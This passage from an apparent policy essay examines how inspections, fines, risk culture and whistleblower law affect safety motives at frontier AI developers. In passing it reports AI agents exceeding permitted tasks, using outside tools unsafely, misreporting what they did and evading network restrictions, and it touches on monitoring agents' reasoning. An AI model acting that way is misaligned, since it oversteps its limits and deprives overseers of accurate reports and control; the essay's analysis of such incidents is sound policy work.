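| **Inspectors** | Decades of experience | Few, with only a few years of experience |

The Californian and Indian studies were possible because the harms they studied could be counted. If injuries happen independently, a study needs about 730 in its comparison group to distinguish a 10% reduction from chance. Researchers could count that many harmful answers from chatbots. But suppose that each of six developers has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that inspections would halve that chance. Over ten years we would expect 0.6 catastrophes without inspections and 0.3 with them, so the number of catastrophes could not show whether the inspections had worked.

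The finding about auditors applies best to AI, because it depends on who chooses and pays the auditors and very little on what they measure. But the remedy applies only to tests that a second team can repeat.

Inspections would probably help in AI too, but not to the same degree. A regulator that visited AI developers unannounced would probably find skipped tests and weak security, and most companies would correct them. The improvement might not last as long as it did in California, because a guard on a saw still works after five years, while a developer may have replaced its model several times by then.

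A developer's safety framework could easily become paperwork that staff fill in ahead of time, like the cards in the mining study. But AI engineers do not share the miners' bitter history of strikes and lockouts, and the letter from more than 1,300 lab employees about competitive pressure suggests that many would welcome outside help. Their trust in their managers probably varies by company.

The nuclear study's correlations between culture and safety cannot usefully be applied to frontier AI developers. A correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant across 63 nuclear sites, but a correlation across six developers would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant, which is far stronger than any the study found.

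Davis-Besse and the MAX are relevant to AI because they show what can go wrong even under experienced regulators. In both cases, as at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, people noticed a warning but work continued. Nuclear regulators do have the advantage of mandatory reporting, which AI regulators could copy quickly. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, but the company had to report the hole, and within two weeks the NRC was asking the operators of similar reactors about the condition of their lids.

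## Whether rules weaken or build the wish to be safe

Inspections and audits can change what a company does without changing what its staff want. Some economists and psychologists think they can also weaken the staff's own wish to be safe. This effect, called crowding out, occurs when attaching a penalty or payment to an action weakens a person's own motive for doing it. If fines for skipped tests had this effect on AI engineers, a law could lead companies to run more tests but leave fewer engineers looking for problems the tests don't cover.

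### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent came after closing time. They counted late parents for four weeks. Then six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later without explaining why. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

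| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness in collecting their children doubled after a fine was introduced, and stayed high when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini had two explanations and could not choose between them. In one, parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. The fine then made it a service they could buy, and it was cheaper than a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

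The other explanation is that the fine changed what penalty parents expected for being late. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and for all they knew, the centre might expel their child. Once the centre announced a fine, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. This more easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, because parents would not forget what they had learned. Conscience may therefore have played no part, in which case the most famous example of crowding out is not an example of it.

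Either way, the study gives reason to worry about small fines. A developer that now fears an unpredictable reaction from the public and the government might come to see California's maximum fine of $1 million as the price of a violation.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result. From January 2013 it fined parents who were late to any of its 32 after-school centres, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attributed this to how the town designed and presented the fine. Parents sat on the working group that designed it, and officials talked about the trouble that lateness caused staff instead of its cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres introduced the fine at the same time, so there was no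 comparison group, and the figures cannot show which of these features mattered.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people recruited online. Those who read about a fine expected to be late less often, and their moral view of lateness did not change in the way the price explanation predicts. But people may not know how they would behave on a busy afternoon, so the survey is weaker evidence than either set of observed pickups.

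### How a penalty can weaken a motive

Economists usually assume that a fine adds to the effect of a person's conscience without changing it. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 experiments that bear on this assumption and found that it commonly fails. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, extended the review to 50 experiments. Crowding out, where an incentive weakens moral motives, was more common than crowding in, where it strengthens them. However, researchers tend to run such experiments where they already suspect an effect, so this result is weak evidence of how often ordinary fines backfire.

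One proposed mechanism is that a penalty changes the kind of decision people think they are making. In an experiment in rural Colombia, people who depended on a forest for their living played a game about sharing one. For eight rounds they took an amount roughly midway between the selfish amount and the amount best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to each other, and they took less. Others faced a fine too small to make restraint more profitable. They held back for two rounds, but by the last three their choices were almost entirely selfish.

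A penalty can also signal distrust. In another experiment, German students sent money to a partner, asked for some of the gains back, and could threaten a fine if the partner returned too little. Partners returned most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and least when he threatened one. People seem to mind a threat much less when it backs a fair demand. The threat reduced returns by 38% when the sender wanted most of the gains for himself, but by only 8% when he proposed an equal split.

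Finally, people may lose interest in a task when they feel that it is no longer their own choice. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, participants acting as employees chose how much to produce for an employer, who could first set a minimum. More than half of the employees who faced a minimum produced only that amount, and employers who set a low minimum earned about half as much as those who set none. Most employees said afterwards that the minimum showed distrust, so the experiment does not separate loss of choice from distrust very well. An experiment with toddlers is clearer, because nobody had threatened or suspected them. They helped an adult pick things up 40% less often after receiving a toy as a reward.

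A list of required safety tests also sets a minimum. But the "employees" had only goodwill as a reason to exceed their minimum, and it was goodwill towards a stranger who had just shown that he did not trust them. An engineer who is worried about a model has a reason to do more than the minimum, whatever she thinks of the regulator.

### Frey's reply to Hume

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey used these findings to argue against Hume's maxim. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argued that laws that treat everyone as a knave risk destroying people's goodwill towards the state. He still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter people who would exploit it, but he thought the law should trust everyone else and involve them in its decisions.

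*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) proposes that outside intervention weakens people's own motives when they find it controlling and strengthens them when they find it supportive. The paper illustrates this with estimates of how much income Swiss taxpayers concealed in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons where citizens decided the most by direct vote, the share of income concealed was about 8 percentage points below the average, after allowing for differences such as income and tax rates. The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty had no statistically significant effect.

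These results fit Frey's argument but don't prove it. People in cantons with strong traditions of civic duty may both vote on more issues and cheat less on their taxes. Tax authorities may also audit more where they suspect more cheating, which would hide any deterrent effect.

For AI, the most important part of the argument is that the damage may spread to conduct that the penalty does not cover. Where a penalty does apply, it can make up for some loss of motive. Suppose a person who values doing the right thing at v complies when

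v + pF > g

where g is the gain from not complying and pF the expected penalty, as before. If the penalty lowers v by c, her conduct still improves as long as pF is larger than c. Where no rule applies, pF is zero and nothing offsets the loss.

Suppose 100 employees have values of v spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that running a required test and searching for an unlisted hazard each take 5 units of effort. Without a penalty, 50 employees do both. Now suppose that skipping the test carries an expected penalty of 6, and that this lowers everyone's v by 1, though not below zero. All 100 then run the test but only 40 search for the hazard, so an inspector who counted only tests would see an improvement and miss the drop in searches.

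There is a little evidence that such effects spread. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a study of Swiss and American bicycle messengers. Those on performance pay were 12–15% more likely to take advantage of a cooperative partner in a game unrelated to their work. The researchers restricted the sample so that differences in who takes such jobs were unlikely to explain the result. Still, playing a short game is very different from deciding whether to investigate a strange answer from a model.

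*In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in *Public Choice*, answers arguments like Frey's by claiming that politics makes people behave like knaves under any constitution, and that strict constitutions cultivate virtue better than lax ones. Something similar may be true of AI companies. Most of the experiments compare people who face a penalty with people under no pressure to behave badly, but engineers at a frontier developer work under a launch schedule that may wear down their wish to be safe faster than any fine would.

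### When rules strengthen motives

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people often obey the law because they think the authorities have a right to be obeyed. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they broke the law less, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. They judged legitimacy more by whether the authorities treated people fairly than by whether they had won their own case. Tyler and Steven Blader later surveyed employees and found a similar pattern in how they followed company rules.

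Tyler's respondents may have understated their offences, and they may think well of the police because they already obey the law. His work also explains why people obey rules better than it explains why they care about what the rules protect, and obedience is little help to the engineer facing a case that no rule covers.

Bowles's reviews include cases where penalties and moral motives reinforced each other. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more to a common fund after learning that others would be punished for not contributing, although their own incentives had not changed. They were apparently willing to cooperate but did not want others to exploit them. The staff of a careful AI company are in much the same position when a rival skips its tests.

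A penalty can also work better when the people subject to it have a say. In a Swiss experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, a mild penalty for not contributing to a shared fund had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but worked much better when the group had voted for it. Groups that vote for a penalty may have more cooperative members to begin with, but a vote also shows everyone that the others disapprove of free riding. In a later Colombian game with 128 villagers, even a low fine kept cooperation high, and when players rejected a fine, cooperation slowly collapsed. The low fine's success conflicts with the earlier forest experiment, so something besides the size of a fine must matter.

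Enforcement may also do the most damage when it is moderate. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people honoured their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was moderate. They suggested that weak enforcement builds trustworthiness, while moderate enforcement erodes it without being strong enough to replace it.

A penalty therefore seems most likely to weaken motives when it is small and fixed, when whoever imposes it stands to gain, and when the people it affects had good motives and no say in it. It is more likely to strengthen their motives if they accept its purpose, helped to design it and know that it also binds people who would take advantage of them. This is a reasonable reading of mixed experimental results, but most of the experiments lasted a few hours and involved students. A penalty can also only crowd out good motives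 where they exist, so this risk is small at a company that cares only about money and may be large at a careful one.

### What is known about AI developers

Baum's view that developers' reactions can decide whether a measure succeeds is still largely untested in AI. In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) proposed that rewards make AI developers feel more competent and free, and that sanctions do the reverse. They also proposed that developers who enjoy their work more will do more on their own initiative to explain and justify their decisions, such as documenting a choice that nobody had asked about. They planned to test this by presenting developers with scenarios that varied the rewards and sanctions, but their paper reports no results. No later study appears to have measured how penalties affect the motives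 of staff at a frontier developer.

Their model may also be too favorable to rewards. They recommend bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults, but the psychological research they draw on found that expected payments often reduce people's interest in a task, whereas praise tends to increase it. They also use "intrinsic motivation" in Deci's strict sense, which excludes an engineer's concern for safety.

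The penalties in current AI law fall on companies, so most engineers will experience them only through their managers. One manager might tell his team that the law gives them a week to find out what is wrong with a model. Another might tell his that the lawyers need 300 test results by Friday. Frey would call the first use of the same law supportive and the second controlling.

### Asking for a healthy risk culture

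Legislators can also try to create the motive directly. Measure 8.3 in the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice commits developers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to make sure the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. In the measure's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, who can challenge decisions about risk. The staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on the reports they receive. The company tells workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy, and does not retaliate against anyone who takes a well-founded concern to the authorities.

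These are only examples, and a developer could keep a promise to promote a culture and still have indifferent staff, because the promise is only to make an effort. The AI Office could still check a good deal. It could ask for the raw survey answers instead of the average, and compare those of junior staff with those of their managers. It could follow a sample of concerns from the first message to the final decision, or find out what happened to the pay and promotion of people who had delayed a launch. The number of concerns is less useful. If 200 testers raise 40 concerns one year and ten the next, the models may have improved or the testers may have stopped reporting them.

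A more direct check would be to plant a few odd results in the company's test records and see who investigates them, much as airport inspectors hide fake weapons in luggage to test screeners. This would come close to observing the engineer's choice on the evening before a launch, but it would also change that choice. If one odd result in ten were planted, and the penalty for ignoring a plant were more than ten times the burden of investigating one result, she would have reason to investigate them all even if she didn't care about safety. However, the method would work best for problems that resemble the planted ones, which someone has to think of first.

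Developers publish little about their culture. In the December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight of twelve developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture, where 10% meant that a framework barely mentioned the subject. The assessment graded published frameworks rather than conduct, so a careless company with a well-written policy could outscore a careful company with a short one. It notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. No developer scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, which is closer to the engineer's problem than any statement of company values.

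### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank has tried to examine the culture of the banks it supervises. After the 2008 financial crisis, it decided that a bank's accounts revealed too little about how its directors made decisions, and it set up a team that included organisational psychologists. The team reads minutes, sends questionnaires, interviews directors and staff, and sits in on board meetings. It starts with visible behaviour, then looks at how members of the group treat one another and at the beliefs behind this. It relies on a conclusion only when several sources support it. A typical finding is that nobody contradicts the chief executive, or that the board has made up its mind before the risk manager speaks. The supervisors then discuss the problem with the board and press it to change.

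The published results are mostly case descriptions. They make it plausible that an outsider can notice habits that directors no longer see, but nobody seems to have compared later losses or scandals at the examined banks with those at similar banks that were not examined.

Two large Dutch banks had serious failures during a period when their supervisor was examining bank culture, which it had done since about 2011. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a case over poor controls against money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors said it had put business before compliance. ABN AMRO paid €480 million over similar failings in 2021. These cases cast some doubt on the supervisor's approach, but they are not a fair test of it, because each examination covered only part of a bank and may have prevented other trouble.

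Critics can also object that the judgements are subjective. A bank can dispute a capital calculation more easily than a finding that its directors are too deferential. Directors may argue more openly than usual while a psychologist is watching. And a supervisor who has spent months coaching a board may be reluctant to punish it.

An AI regulator could still learn something from the method. An observer at OpenAI's launch meeting in April 2025 could have seen how long the managers discussed the testers' hunch about the sycophantic model, and who spoke up for the testers. Watching the board would reveal much less about an engineer working alone.

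A law cannot make anyone care about safety, but it can mandate conditions that help produce a good culture, as well as the outward signs of one. These conditions include protection from retaliation, time to investigate, and bonuses that do not depend on the launch date, all of which an outsider can check. Fining developers for poor survey scores would be a mistake, because managers would then have a reason to coach staff on their answers, and the regulator would lose one of its few ways of finding out what staff think.

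## What safety-motivated staff have been able to do in AI companies

A law can support safety-motivated staff only if a company employs some. Frontier developers employ many people who say they care about safety, and since 2023 some of them have resigned in protest, signed open letters, objected to launches and helped to stop one. The table lists the best-known cases, along with a revolt at OpenAI in which safety was not the staff's main demand.

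| Action | What staff did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff revolt** | November 2023: 95% of OpenAI's staff demanded that Sam Altman return as chief executive | Altman returned and safety-focused directors lost their seats |
| **Resignation** | May 2024: Jan Leike left OpenAI in protest | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| | September 2026: Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction | Lawmakers took notice |
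| **Open letter** | June 2024: 13 current and former staff of two companies asked for "A Right to Warn" | California protected some warnings in 2025 |
| | 2026: more than 600 Google staff opposed classified military work | Google agreed to do the work |
| | 2026: more than 1,300 staff of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Two chief executives also called for a slower pace |
| **Internal objection** | January 2026: a safety executive at OpenAI had opposed a launch | OpenAI dismissed her, giving another reason |
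| | October 2026: three OpenAI researchers had raised concerns and worked with outside evaluators | OpenAI dismissed them, giving another reason |
| **Internal test** | September 2026: OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor | OpenAI shelved the release |

### Leaving and speaking out

Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both leaders resigned in the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it was integrating the group into its wider research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted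 eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left.

Salib saw the departures as strong evidence that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to stay at the leading company, where they can study the best models and raise the alarm if one is dangerous. He argued that such a person would leave only if staying had become pointless. The argument is fairly persuasive about what Leike believed. But his resignation did not change the company as he wanted, since the team he had been defending no longer existed a week later.

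People also leave for mixed reasons. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has talked to many people who left AI companies they thought were careless. In the online discussion of his essay *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he said most of them left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another participant replied that about six people had strongly criticised OpenAI as they left. A former OpenAI employee wrote that he had left partly because he did not trust its leaders, but not because of its safety policies. He thought it was very hard to know which policies to adopt, and that many of the policies he and other safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show.

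Coxon's resignation had a wider audience. The attack on Hugging Face contributed to the decision to resign, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Within about a week of the resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. There is no public evidence that the resignation prompted the essay, and Amodei may already have been writing it.

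Staff usually give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. The signatories of "A Right to Warn", who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They said whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. His refusal, together with press coverage, led OpenAI to change a policy that also affected his colleagues.

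The Google letter failed. According to Lau and Frame (2026) in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, its signatories argued that the contract would put few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI. They made up less than 1% of Google's workforce. The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to judge, because Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace that September and may have agreed with the signatories all along. But unlike a resignation, a letter signed at several companies shows each company that its rivals' employees also want to slow down, which makes an agreement between the companies easier to imagine.

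Staff showed the most power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it did not trust him to be candid. Nearly the whole workforce demanded that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. The staff may have thought the board had behaved badly, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Their success shows that a frontier developer can hardly refuse its staff when almost all of them agree, but that power is little help to a concerned minority.

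Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks pressure on AI companies has been remarkably successful given the modest effort behind it. He attributes this to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing and to the companies' fear of losing talent. That fear can sway even a company that is indifferent to doing the right thing. Suppose a month's delay costs $8 million and replacing a leading researcher costs $10 million. If ten researchers object to a launch and each has a 20% chance of leaving over it, the company expects to lose $20 million by ignoring them, so it should wait. If only three object, it expects to lose $6 million and should go ahead.

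Wiblin also describes a partial success, in which critics attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill for overriding state laws and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. He thinks the changes still would not let a state halt a dangerous model. Most of the criticism he describes came from outside the company, though he urged Anthropic's staff to join in.

### Objections and dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a risky product launch within the previous few weeks and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An innocent company would find it equally hard to prove that it had dismissed someone for other reasons.

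On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He objected that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police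 themselves*.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The researchers denied leaking. In their open letter, they said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

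The public evidence does not settle who is right. Wiblin thinks the reasons looked like pretexts, partly because OpenAI gave each researcher a different one in simultaneous meetings. But he also cites later reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that suggests the dismissals began with a leak investigation. People who work with outside evaluators share sensitive information more often than their colleagues, so they have more chances to break a rule about it, and a company that wanted to dismiss them would probably find a breach. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, one of them from the Superalignment team (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

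The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues act on what they believe might happen to them. If an employee has $2 million of unvested equity and thinks speaking up adds five percentage points to her chance of dismissal, she would expect to lose $100,000 by speaking up. The engineer with three odd answers has little reason to take that risk over what may be noise. Staff may also say less to evaluators, who rely on them to explain which records matter, and embedding an evaluator in a company is much less useful if everyone there is afraid to talk to them.

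### The release that tests stopped

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports Jain saying that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

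This is the best example of safety staff getting what they presumably wanted. The outcome was also better than in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update despite its testers' hunch that something was off. This time, though, the staff had measurements to support them, which the engineer would not have had.

A company indifferent to safety might have made the same decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but might use outside tools or services even when this was unsafe. Customers would not want an agent that takes unauthorised actions and misreports them. OpenAI was also facing subpoenas and public anger over its agents, so another escape would have been unusually damaging. It is impossible to tell from the decision how much was due to staff concern and how much to outside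 pressure. OpenAI also continued to refine the underlying model, and shelving a release does not by itself stop staff from using a model internally.

### Sincere people in a race

Even Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first, has dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

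The argument matches the earlier example of two firms, where one firm's care did not make its rival careful. It may well be correct, but a company that had decided pausing was too expensive would also make it. And if every developer promised to pause only with a significant lead, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when a rushed launch is most likely.

A company can pause without having pledged to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools after an agent got around its network restrictions. Public scrutiny may have done more to cause this pause than any earlier promise would have.

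Some critics within the AI safety community go further and say that safety-minded researchers helped start the race. Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that he wanted the company to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful rivals caught up. He and several future colleagues also published research on how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. Google had invented the design these models use, but its executives did not treat language models as urgent until ChatGPT appeared. The critics therefore think the researchers brought the race forward by at least a few years.

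Defenders reply that someone else would soon have built such models, because the design was public and its commercial value would have become obvious. They can also argue that a safety-minded company uses its position well, since the California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, which OpenAI opposed at first. The critics' estimate of a few years and the claim that the race was inevitable are both guesses. A delay would have helped only if people had used it to develop safeguards or laws, and few were working on either before ChatGPT. Concern for safety did not settle whether the founders should speed up or slow down, and most people on both sides of this argument share that concern.

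### Ten people and 3% of the computing power

Shlegeris asked what safety-motivated staff could do in a company whose leaders do not share their concern. He imagined a developer in a great hurry that talks about AI risk but does not take seriously the chance that its own models will work against it, and ten employees who do. They are free to start projects, as people at start-ups often are, but have so little political capital that they are safe only because letting them work is easier than firing them.

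The ten must therefore use few resources and hardly disturb anyone else's work, because colleagues would quickly get rid of a safeguard that slowed them down. Within these limits, the ten could gather evidence of danger, add some safeguards, do research, and use research by the much larger number of concerned people outside the company. Shlegeris thought that such a group could substantially reduce the risk if it was really thoughtful, and that every major developer should have one.

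He imagined the ten researchers having 3% of the company's computing power, although an equal split among its 1,000 researchers would give them only 1%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt argued for a figure above 1% because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use models, would be easy to justify on other grounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated about 0.3% because the company would value the group's work less than everyone else's. If the company spends $20 billion a year on computing, these estimates range from $60 million to $600 million. Shah thought the group could do useful work even at the low end.

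Another participant compared the 3% with OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years, or 5% a year. Once OpenAI's total computing power had tripled, that yearly share would have been less than 2% of the total. OpenAI did not deliver even that, although one of its co-founders helped to lead the team, so ten people without powerful allies should probably expect less.

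Shah's main objection was that the ten safety researchers would take up colleagues' time. He thought there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do without disturbing anyone else's work, because production systems are complicated and even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would work mostly on models used inside the company. Shah accepted that they could check records of internal use afterwards without causing much trouble. He also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would be skilled enough to win favours, and Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need unusual political savvy.

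On this account, a small group can notice problems more easily than it can stop them. The group could reword the engineer's test requests in the background indefinitely, but it could not get her a week's delay. Similarly, before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages in May, but the evaluations continued. If a law required developers to investigate agents that reach the internet without permission, the ten would no longer be asking colleagues for a favour.

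### How the law protects people who report

A law that relies on staff to report dangers has to protect them from their employers. California's SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees have protection only when they report a violation, such as a misleading safety statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework.

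The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in Congress. The table compares it with SB 53, using the bill's text and the Institute for Law & AI's analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Employees, with wider protection for those who work on serious risks; no contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
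| **What they may report** | Violations of law; for covered employees, also dangers from risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Violations of federal law; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| **To whom** | Government authorities, or people in the company who can act on the report | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can act on the report |
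| **Remedy** | Damages and court orders; state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel that covered employees can use to make reports anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its response, and must update its directors at least quarterly. A director or officer accused in the report does not get these updates, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

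Critics think the law protects too few people and covers too few kinds of warning. Amendments removed protection for contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. A campaigner who had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections told the San Francisco Public Press that the final text covers only certain people and certain kinds of threat. LawAI also criticises the threshold, because it is very hard to predict whether an accident would hurt 49 people or 51. In New York, whistleblowers can already report a danger to a single person. The fine for retaliation is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could cost much more. However, limiting reports of catastrophic risk to people who work on such risks should make the reports better informed.

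The engineer would probably count as a covered employee, because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. The law would protect her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophe threatened, and her three odd answers would probably not meet that standard. She could use the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith, but if her name came out and her manager punished her, she might have no claim. The federal bill would help her more because it sets no minimum number of deaths, though she would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

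Neither text lists outside evaluators among the people staff may report to, so the law would not directly protect an employee who talked to METR, even if she thought it was part of her job. If legislators want evaluators inside companies, they should probably protect the staff who help them. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect the evaluators themselves.

The burden of proof could matter more than the size of the remedy, because motives are hard to establish. Under both texts, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A 60% chance that it would have would be enough in an ordinary civil case, but clear and convincing evidence requires considerably more certainty, so the company would lose. This rule will sometimes punish a company that did nothing wrong,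 but without it a company could safely retaliate whenever it had a plausible excuse.

These laws also depend on people wanting to report. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and the value they place on reporting a danger is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the expected harm to them from retaliation is 8, only 20 would report. If a law cuts that harm to 4, 60 would. At a company where nobody values reporting at more than 3, the same law would produce no reports. The federal bill would not add a financial motive, since it offers no rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

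Officials may also be unable to act on a warning that an employee has risked her career to give. LawAI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate when nobody has broken the law.

The federal bill has made little progress. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senators blocked debate on that bill in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the final version in November. If the protections do not pass with it, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them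 in January.

### Fewer people to notice

Staff have influence partly because developers need them, and developers may soon need fewer people for each piece of work. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the research and development figures. People still seem to be closely involved at OpenAI, where they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to company figures reported by Help Net Security.

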